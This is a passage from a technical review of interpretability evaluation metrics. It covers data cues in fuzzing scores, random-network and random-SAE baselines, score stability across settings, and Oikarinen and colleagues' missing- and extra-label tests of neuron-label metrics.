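The first part depends on r_w, the correlation between real and predicted activations within sequences, and the second on r_b, the correlation between their sequence averages. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between sequences, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each sequence's true average for every token in it would score exactly η, which averages 0.288 on these neurons.

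Suppose a neuron activates on the word "goal" in football reports. The context label "football reports" picks out the right sequences but not the right word, and it could still get most of the second part. Reporting r_w separately, as Chen recommends, would show that the label misses the word. GPT-4's simulations had an r_w of 0.143, so they contained some information about individual tokens.

### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

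A cue in the data does harm only if it changes the scores. For the first 50 features, Chen looked at the fuzzing texts in which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three judges accepted nine, nine and ten of the 11 activating texts with an unmarked centre, and they rejected all five inactive texts with a marked centre. This suggests that the judges weren't following the centre cue, although 16 texts is a very small sample. However, the judges did better on features where the counting rule also did better. They may have noticed the number of marks, or these features may have been easier to judge.

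If judges do use a cue, scores can be too high, in the wrong order, or both. Inflated scores mislead anyone who applies a cut-off or compares results from different software, while a wrong order misleads anyone choosing which features or descriptions to believe.

Suppose a good description of a feature would score 0.85 and a poor one 0.65, but on half of the texts the judge instead follows a cue with an accuracy of 0.98. The scores become 0.915 and 0.815, so both descriptions now pass a cut-off of 0.8 and the gap between them has halved. A cue unrelated to the description can't favour the worse of two descriptions of the same feature, but it can shrink the difference until chance determines which scores higher. It can also change how different features rank, because some have more neatly centred peaks than others.

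Chen tested whether the cue changes how features rank, using preregistered criteria, which are fixed in advance. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It scored 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's centred texts and once on 64-token windows of ordinary web text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. The scores on centred texts had a weaker rank correlation, 0.51, with those of a rule that predicts activity only on the centre token. By Chen's criteria, the analysis didn't show that the cue changes the ranking.

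That is reassuring, but the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen ran it on artificial rankings, it detected harm only once the cue's weight reached 0.6. In a related test, the best-scoring description stayed the same on both kinds of text for 36 of the 49 features. Ten windows per feature were too few to tell whether the other 13 changed because of the cue or noise.

Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the centred texts to 0.331 on the new windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. Part of the fall may have other causes, since the new windows are longer and half of them are random text.

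The new windows also allow a cleaner test of whether the description matters. On them, the best single position, used for all features, scores only 0.015. Shuffling the descriptions among features removes nearly all of the simulators' scores:

| Simulator and data | Real descriptions | Shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, new windows | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new windows | 0.194 | 0.019 |
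| Jev, OpenAI's 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |

These simulators clearly use the descriptions, but a description can beat a shuffled one without being the right one. For example, "animal" would easily beat "table lamp" as a label for the pets unit. The control therefore shows only that a description contains some information about its unit.

The cues are a bigger problem when researchers train a scorer on data that contain them. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's centred texts to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features that weren't in its training data. The same kind of model, trained without descriptions, scored 0.438, or 83 percent as much. On the new windows, the score of the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

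### Describing an untrained network

Shuffling tests whether a score depends on the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether it depends on the network having learned anything. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

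- the normal trained network
- the network as it was before training began
- the trained network with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings that represent the tokens
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each occurrence of a token a new random embedding

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE and judged them by fuzzing. In the largest network, the AUCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The result is weaker for small networks. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored relatively low, and earlier work on a one-layer network also found a clear difference between trained and random versions.

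A likely reason for the overlap is that a token normally has the same embedding every time it appears. Random layers scramble that embedding but don't erase it, so an SAE can still find a feature for a particular word. The noise control removes this regularity. In the largest untrained network, one feature was active on "papers", and its description correctly began with that word.

Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In randomised networks, most features activated mainly on one or a few tokens in every layer. In the trained network, the spread grew in later layers, and some features that responded to many different tokens still had high-scoring descriptions. This difference between the networks is not visible in the average fuzzing score.

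The noise control is also relevant to Chen's findings, because Heap and colleagues used EleutherAI's software. If their version placed marks as the current one does, the judge could have scored well on the noise control from the marks alone. It evidently didn't, since four published examples from the control's early layers have AUCs between 0.46 and 0.57.

### Can a description of an untrained unit be right?

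Heap and colleagues acknowledge a good reply to their result, which is that a random network still processes its input in simple ways, and an SAE may describe that processing faithfully. A description identifies which inputs activate a unit, not how the unit came to respond to them. If a unit in an untrained network is active only on "papers", then the description "the word 'papers'" is correct and should get a high score.

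This defends the label but not the conclusion that people often draw from it, that a network has learned the concepts its descriptions mention or that an SAE has found them. Besides a high average score, showing that requires the random network as a baseline, and probably a measure of how abstract the features are.

The reply also depends on the high-scoring descriptions being accurate, and the published examples give some reason to doubt that they are. In one randomised network, a feature active on "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville", was described as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained network, all five examples printed for one feature contain names beginning with "Kre", such as Kreep and Kreiger. The feature was described as "Prefixes or words starting with 'Re'", often indicating repetition or return. That is wrong for all five names, but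 the description's AUC is 0.961. The judge may have matched the letters "re" and rejected random marks that didn't contain them. Another feature in the trained network was active on "Procter", as in Procter & Gamble. Its description, "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", is far too broad but still scored 0.713.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder determines what an active feature adds to the reconstruction. In one version, the encoder's directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In another, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move only about 37 degrees from its random start.

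Researchers compared a soft-frozen SAE with a normal one on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 200 features from each. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 top-activating sequences, and a second copy used the description to distinguish 50 sequences that activated the feature from 50 random ones that did not. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one (0.88 in the body of the paper).

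They argue that the soft-frozen SAE can't have found the network's own concepts. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, and almost any two random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. They calculate that the chance that any of the SAE's 73,728 directions could reach a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If such an SAE gets nearly the same description score, a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found those concepts.

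That conclusion seems right, but the comparison is weaker evidence about descriptions than it looks. Whether a sequence activates a feature depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so there is no obvious reason its features should be harder to describe. The version with a random encoder is a better control for descriptions, and it did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7. The test also used random negatives, which let vague descriptions score well, so a gap of 0.03 near the top of the scale could hide a larger difference in accuracy.

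Even 30 percent is notable for features whose directions are random. It is consistent with what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. A random direction in a trained network still measures activity that training has organised.

### Random controls for image units

There is less evidence for image models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP's image encoder, but they only looked at images that activated the features at different strengths and didn't score any descriptions. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous.

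Two tests described earlier suggest that overlap with labelled regions separates learned from random units better than fuzzing does, if one looks at the labels as well as the scores. La Rosa and colleagues' search gave untrained units uninformative colour labels even for their strongest activations, and Bau and colleagues' random mixtures of units matched far fewer distinct concepts than the units themselves did.

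The difference may come from the inputs rather than the metric. A random network can pass along a word because it is the same token wherever it appears, whereas two photographs of a dog share no identical piece. Colours recur across photographs, which would explain why untrained image units get colour labels. A closer equivalent of Heap and colleagues' experiment would be to label the units of a trained and an untrained image network with the same method, then compare their scores on generated pictures.

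### How much do the settings matter?

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the description's quality or the network's training. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much scores for the same features moved when they changed one setting at a time, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used SAEs for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored the features with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the texts that express a description are the ones that activate the feature most strongly.

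Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if each feature keeps its own score under every setting, and around 0 if a feature's score in one run reveals nothing about its score in the next. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. For Pythia-160M, they found:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
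|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Some of the variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature may really behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text. The type of SAE made little difference by comparison. In the appendix's breakdown, it accounts for at most 3 percent of the variance, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounts for 15 percent (11 percent in the main text). A published gap between two types of SAE could therefore easily come from different test settings.

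For one feature, five random choices of examples led to nearly identical descriptions, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. All five descriptions had a detection score of 0.65.

Two of these results may look worse than they are. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five choices of examples. Chance alone should move an average over 239 features by only a few hundredths, so something about the test besides the examples probably changed too. Fuzzing's ICC values were low because nearly all its average scores on Pythia-160M were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above guessing, which left few real differences between features to detect.

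Simulation and detection scores were fairly stable when the test texts stayed the same and only the wording of the description changed (last row of the table). This is the most encouraging result in the table because it suggests that the judge responds to what a description means. Comparing two descriptions of a unit on the same texts is therefore safer than comparing scores from different studies.

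Choosing the best features from a single run is much riskier. On both networks, when features were ranked by simulation, detection or purity score, the top tens from two different choices of examples overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several random choices of examples and treating any metric with an ICC below 0.5 with caution, which includes all four metrics on both networks.

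## How can one test whether a metric notices a wrong label?

A score can stay stable across repeated evaluations and still favour the wrong label. To test whether a metric detects errors, researchers can take a label that fits a unit, introduce a known error and check whether the score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics this way in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Five clearly passed, and these did not include recall, AUC or simulation on top-and-random samples.

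These tests are modeled on earlier checks of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced nearly the same map. Such a map can't depend much on what the network has learned. Passing the check doesn't prove that a map is right, and Oikarinen and colleagues likewise describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

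### Nineteen evaluations in one form

In the team's framework, NeuronEval, each score is a function s(a, c) of the two lists introduced at the start, the activation vector a and the concept vector c. The framework covers 19 evaluation methods from earlier studies, most of which used only one or two metrics.

A few evaluations fit the framework loosely or not at all. Some raters judged a group of images as a whole, which counts in the framework as a less precise way of judging each image. Descriptions of what a unit does to the network's output are outside the framework, and Oikarinen and colleagues say this may be its most significant limitation.

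A common form also makes it easy to try metrics that nobody had used for this purpose. One is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The label ranks the inputs, and the curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the ranking. For a yes-or-no label, the paper's formula reduces to

AUPRC = recall × precision + (1 − recall) × γ

where γ is the unit's activation frequency. Inverse AUPRC swaps the roles of unit and label. Spearman correlation is ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Cosine similarity is the same as correlation except that it doesn't first subtract each vector's average. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

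### The two tests

Both tests start from a yes-or-no concept vector c for the correct label, with |c| positives among n inputs, and produce an altered vector c′:

- In the missing labels test, each positive becomes a negative with probability ½. The result imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, all positives stay, and each negative becomes a positive with probability |c| / (n − |c|). On average this doubles the number of positives, which imitates a label that is too broad.

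The change in score for a unit is

Δs = average of s(a, c′) − s(a, c)

after rescaling the metric so that its values run from 0 to 1. The main result, called decrease accuracy, is the share of units for which Δs is below −0.001. A metric passes if its decrease accuracy is above 90 percent in both tests, on real units and on ideal ones. Beyond the tolerance of 0.001, the size of the drop doesn't matter.

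The formula averages over many random alterations, but most of the experiments used only one per unit, so a decrease accuracy near 50 percent is no better than chance. Random deletion, for example, removes positive labels evenly from active and inactive inputs, so precision stays the same on average but moves up or down by luck in any single trial. Its decrease accuracy on missing labels was 46 percent. In a check on one network, averaging 100 deletions per unit lowered precision's decrease accuracy from 47 to 39 percent and raised recall's from 97 to 100 percent.

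### What rarity does to the scores

For a unit that matches its label exactly, simple algebra gives the results. As shares of all inputs, the correct label has TP = γ, TN = 1 − γ and no errors. Deleting half of its positives gives TP = γ/2 and FN = γ/2, so

IoU = (γ/2) / (γ/2 + γ/2) = ½ and accuracy = 1 − γ/2

Doubling its positives gives TP = γ, FP = γ and TN = 1 − 2γ, so

IoU = γ / (γ + γ) = ½ and accuracy = 1 − γ

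IoU therefore loses 0.5 in both tests, while accuracy loses γ/2 in one and γ in the other. The same substitution gives the other losses:

| Metric | Loss, missing labels | Loss, extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | (1 − γ)/2 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | γ/2 | γ |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | γ / (2(1 − γ)) |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | γ / (2(2 − γ)) | 0.25 |

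Recall and precision each have a test in which their scores don't drop, however often the unit is active. Accuracy and the two balanced versions do drop, but where the drop contains γ as a factor, it approaches zero as the unit becomes active on fewer inputs. Missing labels lower accuracy by 0.25 for a unit active on half of all inputs, but by only 0.0005 for one active on one input in 1,000, which is below the tolerance. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that most failures come from poor handling of rare concepts.

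The correlation score drops substantially at every frequency γ. After rescaling, the drop is ½(1 − √((1 − γ)/(2 − γ))) with missing labels and ½(1 − √((1 − 2γ)/(2 − 2γ))) with extra ones, and both are always greater than 0.146.

The team also simulated ideal units at five activation frequencies, from 0.499 down to 0.0001, with 1,000 runs of 500,000 inputs at each. Several metrics scored exactly 60 percent because they always detected the change at the three highest frequencies and never at the two lowest. Accuracy scored 69.7 percent on extra labels because its expected loss at γ = 0.001 equals the tolerance, so it passed or failed those runs by chance.

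By the paper's definitions, AUC equals balanced accuracy when labels and activations are binary, but in the simulation AUC fell about 1.5 times as far as balanced accuracy on extra labels, possibly because the code treats ties differently. AUC fails the test either way, since the drop in its score also shrinks in proportion to γ.

### Results on real units

The experiments on real units used eight settings. Four use image classifiers: the final layer of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet (with added units for broader categories), the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the same two layers of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Two more use CUB200, a dataset of bird photographs with labels for attributes such as wing colour. One of these tests units from a concept bottleneck model, a network with a layer in which each unit learns to detect one named attribute. The other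 tests directions in CLIP's image encoder that the team trained to detect the same attributes. The last two use the output units of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens.

The correct label for a unit trained to detect something is whatever it was trained to detect. Units in the two hidden layers have no such label, so the team used the class or broader category with the highest IoU.

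The table gives decrease accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight settings for real units and over the five frequencies for ideal units. The first five metrics pass, the next two are borderline, and the rest fail.

| Metric | Missing, real | Missing, ideal | Extra, real | Extra, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
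| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 |
| Weighted mutual information | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 |
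| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 60 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 |

Recall, AUC and top-and-random correlation fail the extra-labels test, so they do not penalize labels that are too broad. Precision, inverse AUC and the mean activation difference fail the missing-labels test, so they do not penalize labels that are too narrow. Accuracy and Spearman correlation fail both tests because their scores depend mostly on the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the label. Correlation passes on the full dataset, so its failure on top-and-random samples comes from the sampling described earlier rather than the formula.

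Inverse AUPRC fails only for ideal units that are active on half of all inputs. Doubling the positives then makes the label apply to nearly every input, so almost any ranking gets a near-perfect score. Real units are rarely that active, so this failure matters little in practice.

### What the averages hide

Results for a single metric can differ widely between settings, as these four columns show:

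| Setting | IoU, missing | Inverse AUC, missing | AUC, extra | Mutual information, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, final layer | 95.3 | 21.4 | 30.2 | 99.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, hidden layer | 100 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 100 |
| ResNet-18, scenes, final layer | 56.8 | 41.5 | 59.4 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, scenes, hidden layer | 99.8 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 100 |
| Concept bottleneck, birds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.6 |
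| CLIP directions, birds | 100 | 100 | 90.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-2 small, output | 99.2 | 34.1 | 43.8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL, output | 97.9 | 28.6 | 49.1 | 0 |

The bird settings support the rarity explanation. Each bird attribute in the test appears in at least 5 percent of the images, whereas an ImageNet class appears in 0.1 percent. AUC and inverse AUC do well on the bird attributes and badly everywhere else, so someone who tested metrics only on common concepts would conclude that AUC works.

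IoU did poorly in one setting, the final layer of the scene classifier, where it fell for only 57 percent of units when half of the labels were missing. F1 also fell for 57 percent of units, and AUPRC for 84 percent. All three pass because the pass mark applies to the average across settings. If a metric had to reach 90 percent in every setting, only correlation and cosine similarity would pass.

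The 57 percent probably results from the threshold for counting a unit as active. Suppose a label fits 100 images, but the threshold is so strict that only five images count as active, all of which fit. The IoU is 5/100, or 0.05. Deleting half of the labels leaves an average of 2.5 active images and 47.5 inactive ones that fit, for an IoU of about 2.5/52.5, or 0.048. This drop is so small that chance can easily reverse it. If three of the five active images keep their labels, the IoU rises to about 0.057. IoU therefore behaves like precision when a label fits many more inputs than the unit is active on. IoU can still be a useful metric, but its ability to detect a narrow label depends on a sensible threshold.

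MILAN and CLIP-Dissect choose labels with weighted mutual information, whose results on the extra labels test range from 0 to 100 percent across settings. The metric sums log cᵢ − λ log c̄ over the active inputs, where cᵢ is the label's probability on input i and c̄ is its average over the dataset. Doubling the positives of a perfect label doubles c̄, which lowers the score by λ log 2 for each active input. When λ is zero, this penalty disappears and the metric depends only on active inputs, as recall does. Oikarinen and colleagues set λ separately in each setting and think that small values explain the failures. They recommend against using the metric because a good λ is hard to choose in practice.

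### Real categories instead of random labels

Random alterations only crudely imitate real mistakes. A person who describes a pug unit as "dog" adds all the other dogs, not random images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated both tests on the ImageNet ViT with categories from WordNet, a dictionary organized by meaning. For the extra labels test, they replaced each of 1,000 classes with the smallest category that contains it. For the missing labels test, they replaced each of 400 broader categories with its largest subcategory.

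| Metric | Random half | Largest subcategory | Random doubling | Smallest broader category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| IoU | 96.8 | 91.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| AUPRC | 99.2 | 96.8 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Recall | 96.3 | 92.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5 | 97.4 | 0 | 64.5 |
| AUC | 99.2 | 97.1 | 17.5 | 52.1 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 100 | 99.2 | 47.5 | 70.1 |
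| Precision | 44.2 | 43.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Inverse AUC | 51.6 | 54.5 | 100 | 96.0 |

The same metrics pass both tests, but several of the numbers change a lot, even though the paper calls the results essentially identical. Balanced accuracy detected none of the random doublings but 64.5 percent of the real broader categories, probably because of the size of the categories. For a class that covers one image in 1,000, doubling the positives lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.0005, which is below the tolerance. A category of ten such classes would lower it by about 0.0045. Random doubling is therefore a fairly mild version of a label that is too broad.

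In the missing-labels test, IoU drops to 91.6 percent, just above the pass mark. The largest subcategory may contain most of the images in its parent category, which would make the change smaller than deleting half of the labels.

This check is good evidence that the results also hold for labels that are too broad or too narrow in the ordinary sense, at least for final-layer units. Those units were trained to distinguish each class from similar ones, so a pug unit should be mostly inactive on other dogs, much as it is on random images. A hidden unit may respond weakly to all dogs, which would make the broader label harder to reject.

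### Does the tolerance decide who fails?

The pass marks involve some arbitrary numbers, so the team varied them on the ImageNet ViT. All five passing metrics stayed above 90 percent in both tests when the team changed the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 or 0.01. They also stayed above 90 percent when the team deleted a quarter or two thirds of the labels instead of half, or added a third as many or twice as many labels instead of an equal number.

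The failures depend more on the choice of tolerance. With the tolerance at 0.0001, balanced accuracy detected 99.8 percent of the extra labels and 97.1 percent of the missing ones, so on this network it would have passed both tests. At 0.001 it detected only 23.1 percent of the extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that with a smaller tolerance the metric still fails, but on rarer units. They propose a stricter definition that doesn't require choosing a tolerance. Under it, a metric passes if there is some positive tolerance that its loss exceeds at every activation frequency. Accuracy fails because its loss approaches zero as units become rarer. F1 passes with any tolerance below 1/3, and by the formulas above, correlation passes with any tolerance up to 0.146.

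If scores were exact, the correct label would still come first even when the loss was small. The size of the loss matters because researchers estimate scores from samples. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* bounds the sampling error, so we can compare it with the loss. For a single label, the estimated accuracy on n images is within √(log 40 / 2n) of its true value with 95 percent confidence. The same formula holds for IoU, except that n counts only the images that are active or described.

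Take 50,000 images and a perfectly labelled unit that is active on one in 1,000:

| Metric | Possible sampling error | Loss when half of the labels are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| IoU | 0.19 | 0.5 |

Accuracy is estimated far more precisely than IoU, and in the paper's simulations it converged faster than the four other metrics. But the difference in accuracy between the two labels is only a twelfth of the possible error in accuracy, while the difference in IoU is more than twice the possible error in IoU. By these formulas, if the unit were ten times rarer, distinguishing the labels would take about 100 times as many images with accuracy and ten times as many with IoU. The error bounds are pessimistic because they allow the errors in the two scores to point in opposite directions, whereas scoring both labels on the same images cancels much of the error. Still,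 fast convergence is no reason to choose a metric that fails the label tests.

In the same simulations, inverse AUC and precision converged much more slowly than recall and IoU for a concept found in one input in 1,000. Both slower metrics depend on the few inputs that fit the label. The paper uses the opposite convention, so it calls them AUROC and recall.

### Context labels are a harder test

The extra labels in the main test are unrelated to the unit, so they fall on active inputs only as often as expected by chance. But a context label names something that often appears when the unit is active. No version of the tests includes context labels.

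As with OR clauses, extra positives raise the IoU of an imperfect label if enough of them are active. Adding random images rarely does this, but adding related ones easily can. In the earlier example of a trigger that appears in five of a unit's 50 active images, the trigger's label has an IoU of 0.10. Removing the label from half of its images lowers this to about 0.05, and adding it to five random images lowers it to about 0.09, so IoU passes both tests on this unit. Yet the context label scores higher than the trigger's, at 0.16. Correlation would also rank the context label higher if slightly more of the context images were active.

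A stricter test could replace the correct label with the concept that most often appears with it in the dataset, such as "sea" for "boat". The test would need some images that show one without the other. McCann's discrimination scoring uses a related idea for descriptions of SAE features.

Using IoU to pick the "correct" labels for hidden units favours IoU and F1, because the starting label is by definition the one that IoU scores highest. This is a smaller problem, since deleting labels at random lowers the expected IoU of any label that overlaps with the unit's activity, however the team chose it. Correlation, which had no such advantage, also got 100 percent on both hidden layers. A more serious concern is that the best available label may still be a poor one, in which case the test checks only whether a metric prefers a poor label to a damaged copy of it.

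The choice of units can also hide a metric's weakness. Cosine similarity passes both tests, but its score depends on the unit's average activation. If we add 1 to every activation in the running example, which has 100 active images among 10,000, the unit outputs 2 on those 100 images and 1 on the rest. The correct label then has a cosine similarity of 0.197. The score rises to 0.209 when the extra labels test doubles the label's positives, and a label that fits every image gets 0.995. Cosine similarity would therefore fail the extra labels test on units like this. Adding 1 doesn't change the correlation, because correlation subtracts the average first.

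### When failing a test is useful

A missing positive can also be an annotation error. If annotators overlook half of the images that fit a correct label, the resulting concept vector looks like one from the missing labels test. IoU would then fall from 1 to 0.5, as if the label were too narrow. Inverse AUC would hardly change, so the insensitivity that makes it fail the test is useful when annotations are incomplete.

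Oikarinen and colleagues make this point about CoSy and other evaluations that generate pictures, which count ordinary photographs as negatives even when they show the concept. To also catch labels that are too narrow, they suggest having a model judge every image, including the photographs, or combining the generated pictures with a second evaluation that measures recall.

### Combining metrics that fail

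The second suggestion works because many failing metrics have opposite weaknesses. F1 already combines recall, which fails on extra labels, with precision, which fails on missing ones. The team tried other pairs, also with the harmonic mean, which is close to the lower of two scores when they differ a lot. For a rare unit with a perfect label, each test lowers either AUC or inverse AUC to 0.75 and leaves the other near 1, so their harmonic mean falls to about 0.86, however rare the unit is.

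On ideal units, this pair passed both tests. Recall combined with AUC still failed, because both tolerate labels that are too broad. Results were less clear on real units, where AUC with inverse AUC reached only 89 percent for missing labels on the ResNet-50's hidden layer. Balanced accuracy with its inverse passed in both settings tried, and its lowest result was 91 percent. Combining metrics can also save money, since raters could measure recall on a few active images while generated pictures are used to estimate precision.

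*From Input to Output* (2026) applies a similar idea to SAE features in language models. A language model writes some prompts that fit a description and others that are close in meaning but fall just outside it, which makes them a harder test than random text. One score measures whether the first group activates the feature, another measures whether the second group leaves it inactive, and the feature's overall score is their harmonic mean. A description that is too broad should get a low first score, and one that is too narrow should get a low second score.

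To score a set of features, however, the paper averages each part across the set and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. If half of the descriptions scored 1 on the first part and 0 on the second, and the other half scored the reverse, every description would score 0 but the set would score 0.5. Averaging the individual scores would be more informative.

### Use of the tests since 2025

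The crowd study in *Beyond Top Activations* is the most direct application of the two tests so far. The team chose correlation because it passes both. Researchers still use metrics that fail. In April 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues and Bouanani and colleagues both reported inverse AUC on generated pictures, though they also reported correlation over real images.

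## Do the metrics that pass find the right label when it is known?

The missing and extra labels tests compare a correct label with altered copies of it. In practice, a metric has to pick the correct label out of hundreds of real ones, some far more common than others. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, using units trained for known functions. The five metrics that passed the label tests ranked highest on average, with correlation first. But some margins are small, and the results depend heavily on which wrong labels are among the candidates.

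### Ranking every pair of unit and label

The experiment takes a set of units and a list of labels that includes the correct one for each unit. The metric scores every unit with every label. With 1,000 units and 1,000 labels, there are a million pairs, of which only 1,000 are correct. Sorting all the pairs by score gives one ranking, and the result is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of pairs above a cut-off that are correct, and recall is the share of correct pairs that are above it. The result is 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect one, and random scores would get about 0.001 in this example.

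All the units share one ranking, so a metric can score the correct label highest for every unit and still get an imperfect result. Suppose one unit scores 0.9 with its correct label and 0.7 with a wrong one, while another scores 0.6 and 0.2. The correct label scores higher for both units, but the first unit's wrong label outranks the second unit's correct one, so the result is only 0.83. This test is stricter than necessary for choosing a single unit's label, but it suits people who compare scores across units to decide which descriptions to believe.

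In each setting, the team used 5 percent of the units to choose thresholds and tested on the rest. Nobody can tune thresholds this way for units with unknown functions, so the results for metrics that need a threshold are probably a little optimistic.

The table shows four of the metrics in all ten settings. F1 always gets the same result as IoU.

| Units | Source of labels | Correlation | AUPRC | IoU | Recall |
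|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 1,000 ImageNet classes | Dataset | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same | SigLIP | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| The same, plus 400 broader categories | Dataset | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.083 |
| The same, plus 400 broader categories | SigLIP | 0.703 | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.576 |
| ResNet-18, 365 scene classes | Dataset | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
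| The same | SigLIP | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.792 | 0.762 |
| Concept bottleneck, 112 bird attributes | Dataset | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.639 | 0.396 |
| CLIP directions, 112 bird attributes | Dataset | 0.468 | 0.298 | 0.279 | 0.108 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 tokens | Text | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2 XL, 500 tokens | Text | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Average | | 0.877 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.672 |

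The paper's list of settings gives the dataset as the source of labels for the CLIP directions, but the heading over the results gives SigLIP.

Cosine similarity came second on average, at 0.867. IoU averaged only slightly higher than inverse balanced accuracy (0.809) and precision (0.804), which failed the label tests. Precision even beat IoU on the bird attributes in the concept bottleneck model. This experiment alone is a weak reason to prefer IoU to precision.

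Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that continuous metrics did somewhat better because turning activations into yes-or-no values discards information, and because no single threshold suits every unit. That can't be the whole explanation, because Spearman correlation doesn't need a threshold either and it came last, with 0.085.

### What general labels do to the ranking

On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recall, precision, IoU, accuracy and both balanced accuracies all score 0.9989. They tie because every class has the same number of images and the threshold makes every unit active on the same number. The number of true positives then determines the numbers of false positives, false negatives and true negatives. All these metrics therefore rank the unit-class pairs identically, so this setting can't show which metric is better.

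The test also contains no label that is too broad, because no ImageNet class includes another. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added 400 broader categories, both as units and as labels. A pug unit then had to be matched with "pug" rather than "dog" or "animal". Recall's score fell from 0.999 to 0.083, because every broader label that covers pugs also gets perfect recall. That is about one in twelve, which is what the test would give if each unit's correct label tied with eleven others.

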